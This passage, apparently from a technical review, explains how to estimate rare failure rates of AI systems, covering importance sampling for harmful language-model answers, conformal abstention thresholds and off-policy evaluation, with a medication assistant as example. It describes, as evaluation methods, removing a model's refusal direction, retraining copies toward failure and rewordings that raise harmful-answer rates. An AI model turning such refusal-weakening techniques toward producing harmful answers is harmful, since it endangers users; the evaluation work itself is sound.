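Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts, and an altered copy gives the same answer 20% of the time. Each dangerous answer from the copy then gets a weight of $0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005$. About 100 of 500 answers from the copy will be dangerous, so the estimate will be about $100 \times 0.0005/500 = 0.0001$, the true rate. Its standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers to match that precision.

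Real savings are much smaller because weights vary between answers. An answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios between the two models for each of its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% on every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 100-token answer changes by a factor of nearly 14,000. A few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

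Angell and colleagues build the proposal by altering the tested model's internal activity. They compare this activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which it differs, and partly remove that direction so that the model refuses less. To keep the importance weights stable, they can blend the altered model with the original, or let the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests, favouring proposals close to the original model's distribution of harmful answers.

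They matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The evidence for estimates that low is weaker, because they checked their results against 10,000 plain samples, which contain only one failure on average at that rate, and left out requests for which the plain samples contained none. The comparison is stronger evidence at a rate of one in 1,000, where it rests on about ten failures.

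Because the estimates took less computation, the researchers could also study how much a request's wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to an estimated 19% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, drawing 100 plain samples per prompt from Phi-4 produced at least one harmful answer for 5% of the originals and 31% of the worst rewordings. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to the exact wording tested, and a low value for one phrasing of a dosage question is weak evidence about the next patient's phrasing.

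Angell and colleagues then used the probabilities for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But the split was random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both groups, which makes this easier than predicting the risk of new requests. Their prediction also uses only the range of probabilities seen in the test. For a much larger deployment, an evaluator would have to add an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues.

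Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that this approach needs some failing answers to tune the proposal, and these can be hard to find when failures are very rare. They instead retrain a copy of the model to make the failure more likely, using a smooth measure of progress that gives a signal before any failure occurs. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original. For one group of simple events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation needed to train the copy. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion weights, and precision was still modest. For events rarer than one in ten million, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs.

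Other methods leave the model unaltered. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics, although Yang and colleagues report that its method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the original model write many answers at once and pause it at intervals. Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each representing 1% of the probability, and one seems to be heading towards an overdose. The program replaces it with ten copies representing 0.1% each. To make room, it removes some of the ordinary answers and adds their probability to those that remain. The final estimate is the total probability represented by the dangerous answers.

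With 1,024 samples on three kinds of harmful request, this method's average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference values, against 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. This comparison is weak evidence about rare failures, because the true rates for two of the three kinds were 2.6% and 3.8%, and plain sampling would have found about 27 and 39 failures with the same budget. On both kinds, the altered model used in the method of Angell and colleagues failed less often than the original model, which suggests that the researchers had not tuned it well. On a rarer event, a toxic continuation of a children's story with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best versions of the new method were only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

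### Estimating without a failing example

An importance-sampling estimate is zero if the proposal never produces a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the hash's outputs behave like random numbers.

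They therefore proposed *activation extrapolation*, which estimates the probability from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Before a model outputs a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. In their experiments, it then outputs the highest-scoring token. The evaluator can record how far a dangerous token's score falls below the highest score. Suppose this shortfall averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 2. The model outputs the dangerous token when the shortfall reaches zero, five standard deviations below the average. If the shortfalls follow a normal distribution, this happens about once in 3.5 million inputs. If they follow a logistic distribution, which has a similar middle but heavier tails, it happens about once in 8,700. Several thousand ordinary inputs could fit either distribution tolerably well, but the two estimates differ by a factor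 of about 400.

Wu and Hilton's main version of the method instead splits the internal activity for each input into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they are also independent, which is a stronger condition. It then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, so 65,536 inputs give more than four billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations in which the model would output the dangerous token.

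"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested the methods on very small language models, with one to four layers, and on events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling did best, the recombination method came second, and fitting a bell curve to the shortfall was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Each event was the output of a single token after a string of random ones, which is much simpler than a dangerous dose.

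Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark with a new method and a new way of scoring. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If $s$ is the dangerous token's lead over its best rival, and $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ are rising levels, then

$$P(s \ge 0) = P(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

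The program splits the estimate for an event with a probability of one in 100 million into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, it discards the points below the current level, copies the rest and moves the copies slightly at random. The points represent the model's internal activity rather than text, so the program doesn't have to find an input that causes a failure. It requires a formula for how internal activity normally varies, and Parulekar and Liu fit one with heavier tails than a bell curve. They caution that some of the points may not correspond to any text.

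Their new scoring rule deals with a weakness in the earlier comparison. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $\hat p$, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

This is infinite when an estimate is zero, as importance-sampling estimates often were. Wu and Hilton avoided the problem by adjusting each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The penalty is also lopsided, since an estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. Parulekar and Liu replace it with

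$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt,$$

multiplied by a factor that gives rare and less rare events similar influence. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite at zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error, which is roughly even at 1.5 and tilts towards punishing underestimates as $\alpha$ rises.

The choice of $\alpha$ changed which method won. With equal weight on overestimates and underestimates, the new method beat recombination on two of the three models and tied on the third. With $\alpha = 2$, recombination won because it tends to overestimate, and underestimates were penalized more heavily. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance how much worse an underestimate is, just as the pass mark for release depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. The benchmark's true values are also uncertain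 for the rarest events. At one in a billion, they are based on about four observed cases, which gives a standard error of nearly 50%.

### Earlier work on robots and cars

Engineers faced the same problem with simulated robots and cars before language models were widely used. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated human body that had learned to stay standing and fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester would need more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the body had needed to learn the task.

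They trained a *failure predictor*, a network that estimates the chance of failure from the starting position. The finished system fails too rarely to provide much training data, so they used records from earlier in the learning process, when falls were common. If $f(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure from starting position $x$, the best proposal samples positions in proportion to their normal frequency times $\sqrt{f(x)}$. Relative to its normal frequency, a position with a predicted failure rate of one in 100 is then tested ten times as often as one with a rate of one in 10,000. As before, weights correct for the unequal sampling, so errors in the predictor make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, provided the predictor never assigns a zero chance of failure to a position from which the system can fail.

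| Task | Attempts to find one failure, plain testing | With the predictor | Attempts to estimate the rate within a factor of three, plain testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Simulated body | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

This method saves far more testing in finding a failure than in estimating a failure rate. A tester needs only one bad starting position to find a failure, but has to sample all the important kinds to estimate the rate. For the medication assistant, the company could train a predictor on the mistakes of earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues note that this fails if the final system goes wrong in ways its predecessors never did.

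In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues applied a similar idea to driverless cars. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to make dangerous manoeuvres when these mattered most and to drive normally otherwise. They then used importance weights to convert the resulting crash rate into an estimate for ordinary traffic. The team tested a real car on a track among simulated vehicles and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by the accuracy of the model of how people normally drive.

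### How the assumptions can fail

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test questions and deployment questions come from the same source. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new applications. A company can check the assumption by measuring elicitation probabilities in a trial. In the worked example, ten of the 1,000 test questions had a probability of at least 0.001, so about 100 of 10,000 trial questions should reach that level. Finding 400 would be a clear sign that patients ask riskier questions than the pharmacists wrote. The check cannot reveal a failure that depends on conditions absent from both the test and the trial.

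Extrapolation also assumes that the tail keeps its shape. An evaluator with 10,000 questions can fit the line to random groups of 1,000 and compare the forecasts with the highest probability found among the remaining questions. If the true values are consistently higher than the forecasts, or the fitted slope changes as the groups get larger, the line is unreliable. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their own method's worst underestimates to a mismatch between the fitted tails and the real ones.

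This check works only for gradual changes. Suppose one question in 100,000 concerns an unusual combination of drugs, and the assistant always gets it wrong. A test of 1,000 questions has a 1% chance of including such a question. If the test includes none, the forecast for 100,000 questions remains 0.13, because the ten highest scores contain no information about a failure with a separate cause. There is nevertheless a 63% chance that the true figure is 1.

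Importance sampling is reliable only if the proposal produces every important kind of failure often enough to appear in the test. In the earlier example of a question that gets a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, half of that probability might come from doses in milligrams and half from doses in teaspoons. The altered copy might give the milligram error 20% of the time but the teaspoon error only once in 10,000 attempts. The estimate would then be correct on average over many tests, but rarely close to the true value in any one of them. In 95% of tests with 500 answers, no teaspoon error appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. In nearly all the other tests, one appears with a weight 2,000 times that of a milligram error, and the estimate is about ten times too high.

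Evaluators often look for this problem by calculating the effective sample size of the failures from their weights $w_i$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

If a test produces 100 milligram errors and no teaspoon errors, the effective sample size is 100, which suggests a reliable estimate. A single teaspoon error reduces it to 1.1. The effective sample size therefore reveals the problem only when the test includes a teaspoon error, the neglected kind of failure, and 95% of tests include none.

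Liu and colleagues showed the effect by changing the definition of failure after sampling. They had built proposals to find highly toxic stories, then lowered the threshold to include milder ones. With the same samples, Angell and colleagues' method gave estimates that were 58% too low. Liu and colleagues' own method samples only from the original model, and most versions of it were within about 2% of the reference value. A company that widens its definition of a dangerous dose should therefore draw new samples from a new proposal.

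The evaluator can also build two proposals differently, one by altering internal activity and one by retraining, for example, and compare the estimates. If the estimates differ greatly, at least one proposal misses some failures, but if they agree, both could still miss the same ones. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a plain test in parallel and relying on it if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects against overlooking a common failure, but 500 plain answers would almost certainly miss a teaspoon error that occurs once in 20,000.

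## Setting a threshold for when the system may act

If a medication assistant fails too often, the company can still use it by letting it answer only when its confidence is high and passing the other questions to a pharmacist. Researchers call this *abstention*. It requires a confidence score, such as the probability the model gives its answer or the share of repeated answers that agree, and a threshold that the score must reach. The score alone doesn't limit the failure rate, because a model can be confidently wrong, but an evaluator can use held-out questions to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit. In the examples below, a failure is any answer that a pharmacist would correct, dangerous or not, because such errors are common enough to measure with 1,000 questions.

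### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's confidence scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the assistant has to pick one of four maximum daily doses and gives each a probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the four steps of split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, as follows.

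1. Collect $n$ questions with known answers that played no part in training. These are the *calibration set*.
2. Give each one a score, $s_i = 1 - (\text{probability the model gave the correct answer})$.
3. Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable share of misses, and let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score.
4. For a new question, keep every answer whose score would be at most $\hat q$.

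With 1,000 questions and $\alpha = 10\%$, $\hat q$ is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every dose with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the four doses probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. The company could let the assistant answer when the set contains one dose and refer the question to a pharmacist otherwise.

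If $Y$ is the correct answer to a new question $X$, and $C(X)$ is the set, then

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new one to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,001 possible ranks, so it is among the lowest 901 with probability 901/1,001, or just over 90%. Nothing in this argument depends on how good the model is. A bad model gets the same guarantee, but its sets are too large to be useful.

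Groups of related cases can break exchangeability. *PathoSafe*, a study of software that recognises pathogens in microscope images, tested a certificate computed as if every cell were a separate case. The certificate held on only 20% of re-splits that prevented leakage between calibration and test data.

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration questions, the true coverage of any one set of thresholds is typically between 88% and 92%.

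More importantly for the company, the guarantee does not limit the error rate among the questions the assistant answers. If half of all questions get a single-dose set and all the misses fall in that half, the assistant will be wrong on 20% of the questions it answers. Dong and Shinnou (2026) therefore argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* that a system that either answers or abstains needs a guarantee on the errors among its answers.

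### Testing one threshold after another

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a method for guarantees of this kind. For each threshold $\lambda$, the evaluator starts from the hypothesis that the error rate $R(\lambda)$ exceeds the limit $\alpha$, and tries to reject it. If the assistant gives $k$ wrong answers in $n$ cases, the p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors when the true rate is exactly at the limit:

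$$p = P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le k\bigr).$$

For example, an evaluator might use 1,000 calibration questions, limit the rate of wrong answers to 2%, and accept a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a threshold. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the evaluator would expect 20 wrong answers. The probability of 12 or fewer would be 3.8%, and the probability of 13 or fewer would be 6.4%, so a threshold passes only with 12 or fewer wrong answers. This is equivalent to requiring that the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound be at most 2%.

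An evaluator who tries many thresholds can divide the 5% by the number of thresholds, as with repeated attempts at a test. With 100 thresholds, each p-value must be at most 0.05%, which allows only six wrong answers instead of 12. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead test each threshold at the full 5%, in an order fixed beforehand, usually from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

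The result depends heavily on whether the company limits wrong answers as a share of all questions asked or as a share of the answers given.

| Confidence threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | p-value, all 1,000 questions | p-value, answered questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 420 | 3 | 0.000003 | 0.031 |
| 0.90 | 610 | 7 | 0.0007 | 0.079 (stop) |
| 0.85 | 760 | 12 | 0.038 | not tested |
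| 0.80 | 850 | 13 | 0.064 (stop) | not tested |

The company can use a threshold of 0.85 and answer 76% of questions with the first denominator, but it has to use 0.95 and answer 42% with the second. A patient who receives an answer would care about the second measure. By the first, an assistant that answered 20 of the 1,000 questions and got ten of them wrong would pass.

Counting only answered questions also makes very strict thresholds impossible to certify, because even with no errors, the p-value stays above 5% until the assistant has answered 149 questions. An evaluator who starts with a threshold that leaves fewer than 149 answers will have to stop at once. Evaluators should therefore choose a starting threshold that leaves enough answers, and do so before looking at which answers are wrong.

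Some published procedures omit conditions that their proofs require. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with the 5% divided among them. But the algorithm printed in their paper tries every score in the calibration data, without dividing the 5%, and keeps the largest threshold that passes. The error rate among answers can fall and rise again as the threshold loosens, so a search over all thresholds has many chances to find one that passes by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example of this problem with a related rule, which takes the largest threshold that looks safe on the calibration data. The rule exceeds its error limit even though all the data are independent draws from one source. The paper's remedy starts from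 a threshold already shown to be safe by some margin and loosens it only a little. When the margin is small, the remedy can hardly loosen the threshold at all.

The same shortcut may explain a result in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026). They chose a threshold that was supposed to leave at most a 5% chance of a small language model's error rate exceeding 10%, but the measured error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of trials. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but an exact bound should hold for a set of any size. The excess seems likelier to come from taking the largest passing threshold out of 100 without a correction, and from chance variation in the roughly 500 answers used to check each threshold.

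### The price in unanswered questions

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit on how often a system must abstain. Suppose the assistant would be wrong on a share $\mu$ of all questions, and abstains on a share $a$. In the best case, every answer it withholds is a wrong one. The error rate among the remaining answers is then $(\mu-a)/(1-a)$, and keeping this at or below $\alpha$ requires

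$$a \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If the assistant would get 60 of the 1,000 calibration questions wrong when it answers all of them, it has to withhold at least 4.1% of its answers to meet the 2% limit. The threshold of 0.95 in the table withholds 58%. At a million questions a month and five minutes a question, pharmacists would have about 48,000 hours of work each month.

Most of this gap comes from the small number of calibration questions. All four thresholds in the table have observed error rates below 2%. With 10,000 calibration questions and the same proportions, all four would pass, and the assistant could answer at least 85% of questions. The rest of the gap depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score carried no information, a stricter threshold would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and the error rate would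 not fall.

Kotte's experiments show how hard it is for language models to meet these conditions. A model with 72 billion weights had an average error of 24% at finding names in news text, so it must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% limit. On a set of open questions where models had an average error of 80%, they must withhold at least 78% to meet the same limit. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and strict error limit, the best of three methods found a threshold it could certify in only 80. None of those 80 thresholds exceeded its error limit on the test data in the main run. Part of the difficulty was that scores based on the model's token probabilities were barely better than chance at telling good outputs from bad ones on the three name-finding datasets. Agreement among repeated answers did clearly better.

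A threshold can also keep errors within the limit by letting the system act on very few cases. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested language models as decision-makers under changed conditions. One variant acted on 60% of cases with a 10% error limit but on only 1.4% with a 5% limit. It exceeded the 10% limit in six of 27 tests and never exceeded the 5% limit, but the stricter limit is easy to meet when a system rarely acts. The error rate on cases where a system acts therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how often it acts.

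### Safe on average, unsafe for some

The guarantees so far are averages over everyone who asks, so they can hold even when the assistant is often wrong for one group. Suppose 5% of the questions it answers are about infants, and it gets 30% of those and 0.5% of the others wrong. Its overall error rate is just under 2%, which meets the limit.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Each patient wants *conditional coverage*, a 95% chance of a correct range for someone with exactly their characteristics.

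Vovk and, in separate work, Lei and Wasserman had already proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. When characteristics such as weight vary continuously, any method that guarantees it for every possible distribution must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient. The calibration data contain nobody exactly like the new patient, so the evaluator cannot rule out that this patient is an exception without assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes.

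Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve it is to make the ranges wide enough to miss only 0.5% of all patients, because even if every miss fell in one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most 5%. They proved that no method can do essentially better, so the weaker guarantee requires ranges about as wide as 99.5% coverage would.

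The evaluator can do better for a limited number of groups named in advance by calibrating a separate threshold for each. If a patient belongs to more than one group, the evaluator can apply the most cautious of those groups' thresholds. This approach needs more data. With a 2% limit, each group needs at least 149 answered questions even if none of the answers is wrong, and a calibration set of 1,000 with 5% about infants has only 50. To keep the chance of setting an unsafe threshold for any of ten groups to 5%, the company needs at least 263 answered questions for each. A guarantee for infants as a whole still does not extend to premature infants as a subgroup.

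Salem and colleagues compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, using 1,172 school science questions and a 10% error limit. The language model Qwen3-4B got 12.6% wrong when it answered everything. With a single threshold, it answered 85% of questions and got 7.0% of those wrong. With separate thresholds, it answered 48% and got 1.8% of those wrong. That error rate is far below the limit, so the method withheld many answers it could have given.

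The separate thresholds do protect against changes in the mix of questions, because if every group's error rate is below the limit, the error rate of any mixture of the groups is too. When Salem and colleagues changed the proportions of easy and hard questions, the error rate under the single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

### When the data or the system change

Changes to the system can void the guarantee even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight small language models on multiple-choice exam questions for 90% coverage. They varied only the numerical precision of the weights and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. When the settings were the same in calibration and use, coverage was 90.2%. For one low-temperature,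 low-precision configuration, calibrating under other settings reduced coverage to 64% on average and 51% at worst.

A lower temperature makes a model look more certain without making it more accurate. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example, 0.60 and 0.25 become about 0.83 and 0.14. The second dose now falls below the cut-off of 0.15, so the set shrinks to one dose and the assistant answers a question it would previously have referred. The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage. The company can calibrate under every setting it might use and apply the most cautious threshold. This restores the guarantee for those settings but makes the sets larger.

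Other language models can have a similar effect. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examined systems in which several models see one another's answers. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the other models all gave the same wrong answer. On questions where the model had low confidence, coverage fell from 87% to 47%, while the overall average that an operator would monitor was still 76%.

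If only the mix of questions changes, an evaluator can give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, as *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does. Reweighting does not help when the same question produces different scores, as happens after a change of temperature or under pressure from other models.

Kotte tested the hardest case, choosing thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 attempts, and adjusting the threshold during use, based on errors among the answers given, did no better. The models' average error on the new datasets was at least 40%, so they would have had to withhold at least a third of their outputs to meet the limit. A stricter procedure, which releases answers only while the accumulated evidence shows that the error rate is within the limit, never exceeded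 it. But it would require pharmacists to check every answer, including those the assistant withheld.

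## Judging a decision policy from records of past decisions

A system that chooses treatments is harder to test on old cases than the medication assistant, whose answers to old questions a pharmacist can check. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, of whom 800 received treatment A and 200 received treatment B, and a learned system recommends B for everyone. The records show how the 800 patients did on A, but not how they would have done on B.

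*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new decision policy would perform, using records of decisions made under an older one. A *policy* here is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each patient. The method exposes no patient to an untested policy, but it relies on assumptions that the records cannot confirm.

### Weighting the records

Doctors do not choose treatments at random. In this example they gave B more often to severe cases, so averaging the outcomes of the 200 patients who received B could give the hospital a misleading estimate.

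| Patients | Given B | Recovered on B | Recovered on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mild cases | 50 (10%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 405 of 450 (90%) |
| 500 severe cases | 150 (30%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 175 of 350 (50%) |

B did as well as A in mild cases and better in severe ones, but its overall recovery rate was lower, at 67.5% compared with 72.5% for A. If everyone received B and its recovery rates for mild and severe cases held, 75% would recover, compared with the 71.5% who recovered under the doctors' own choices.

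Weights can correct for the doctors' choices, as they do when an evaluator samples rare outputs from an altered model. Let $x$ describe the patient, $a$ the action and $r$ the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise). Let $\pi_b(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the doctors choose $a$, and $\pi_e(a \mid x)$ the probability that the new policy does. The new policy's value is

$$V(\pi_e) = E_x\Bigl[\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)\,E[r \mid x,a]\Bigr] = E_x\Bigl[\sum_a \pi_b(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}\,E[r \mid x,a]\Bigr].$$

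The last expression is an average over the doctors' own decisions, so the average of $r\,\pi_e/\pi_b$ over the records estimates it. Patients who received A get a weight of zero because the new policy never chooses A. Mild cases on B get a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$, and severe cases on B get $1/0.3 \approx 3.33$. The estimate is $(45 \times 10 + 90 \times 3.33)/1000$, or 75%. Only 200 records have nonzero weight, and their unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to 150. The standard error is 7 percentage points.

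A model that predicts outcomes can make the estimate more precise. Let $\hat q(x,a)$ be the predicted chance that patient $x$ recovers after action $a$. The *doubly robust* estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid x_i)}\bigl(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Like prediction-powered inference, it starts with a prediction for every case and corrects it using the cases with known outcomes. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proved that it is accurate if either the outcome model or the model of past decisions is good. For the policy that always gives B, suppose the evaluator believes the doctors' probability of choosing B is $\hat p$ when it is really $p$, and predicts recovery with probability $\hat q$ when it is really $q$. The average error is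 then

$$E\Bigl[\Bigl(\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1\Bigr)(q - \hat q)\Bigr],$$

which is zero if either factor is zero for every patient.

Suppose the model predicts that 85% of mild cases and 70% of severe ones would recover on B, when the true rates are 90% and 60%.

| Method | Correct probabilities of receiving B | 20% assumed for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 75% | 67.5% |
| Outcome model alone | 77.5% | 77.5% |
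| Doubly robust | 75% | 71.3% |

With the correct probabilities, the doubly robust estimate also has a standard error of only 3 points, but it is wrong when both models are wrong.

### Many decisions in a row

Doctors often make a series of decisions about one patient. The weight of a record is then the product of the ratios for each of those decisions. If doctors choose B with 20% probability at each of ten independent decisions, a policy that always chooses B matches $0.2^{10}$ of the records, or about one in ten million. A hospital with 1,000 records would almost certainly have no match, and a single match would get a weight of nearly ten million.

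*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the doubly robust estimate to sequences of decisions. This reduces the variance, but it cannot make up for a lack of records that match the new policy's decisions. Another common way to reduce variance is *self-normalisation*, which divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of possible outcomes but introduces some bias.

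### A lower bound before release

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a policy needs to know how bad it could plausibly be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived a lower confidence bound that can cope with very large weights. Let $X_i$ be the weighted outcome of record $i$, which must not be negative. The method caps each one at a limit $c$, so that $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

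$$V(\pi_e) \ge \bar Y - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2\,s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $s_Y^2$ is the sample variance of the capped values. A high cap makes the second term large, while a low one discards too much of the average. The evaluator has to choose $c$ without looking at the records used for the bound, so Thomas and his co-authors set aside a twentieth of the data for choosing it.

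For the hospital, no weight exceeds 10, so $c$ can be 10. The 95% lower bound is $0.75 - 0.09 - 0.19$, or about 47%. That is far below the 71.5% the doctors achieved, so the records do not justify the change, even though the 75% estimate is higher than the doctors' rate. With the same proportions, the hospital would need about 35,000 records for the bound to exceed 71.5%.

Capping the weights matters far more for sequences of decisions. On 100,000 simulated runs of a standard control problem with 20 decisions each, the average weighted outcome was 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method gave a lower bound of 0.154, while a standard bound, which allows for the largest weight that could occur, gave −5,831,000. In a simulation of online advertising based on real data, the method needed two million visitors to show that a new policy earned more clicks than the old one. The true improvement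 was about 12%.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues later developed a tighter bound for single decisions in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020). *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses confidence bounds to decide automatically when to deploy a new policy. People evaluating sequences of decisions often use approximate intervals based on the normal distribution, because strict intervals are usually too pessimistic. The approximate intervals can be much too narrow when a few records carry most of the weight.

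### Algorithms that may decline to answer

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues built such a test into the learning algorithm. They call algorithms of this kind *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a measure of harm $g$, which is positive when a policy is unacceptable, and a tolerated risk $\delta$. The algorithm then works as follows.

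1. It splits the records into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

The chance that the Seldonian algorithm returns a harmful policy is at most $\delta$. In one experiment, it adjusted insulin doses for simulated people with type 1 diabetes, and $g$ measured any increase in low blood sugar. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm proposed no such policy in 200 trials, and found improvements using one to five months of data.

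The guarantee limits how often harmful candidates pass, so a policy that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be safe. Suppose 100 hospitals run the algorithm with a 5% limit, and the candidate is harmful in 90 of them. Four or five harmful candidates may pass. If the test is weak and only two of the ten safe candidates pass, most of the released policies are harmful, even though the algorithm has met its limit. The guarantee no longer holds if developers respond to "no solution found" by trying again on the same records without correcting for the repeated tests. It also covers only the harm the user defined, so a policy that passes a test for low blood sugar may still cause high blood sugar.

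### What the records must contain

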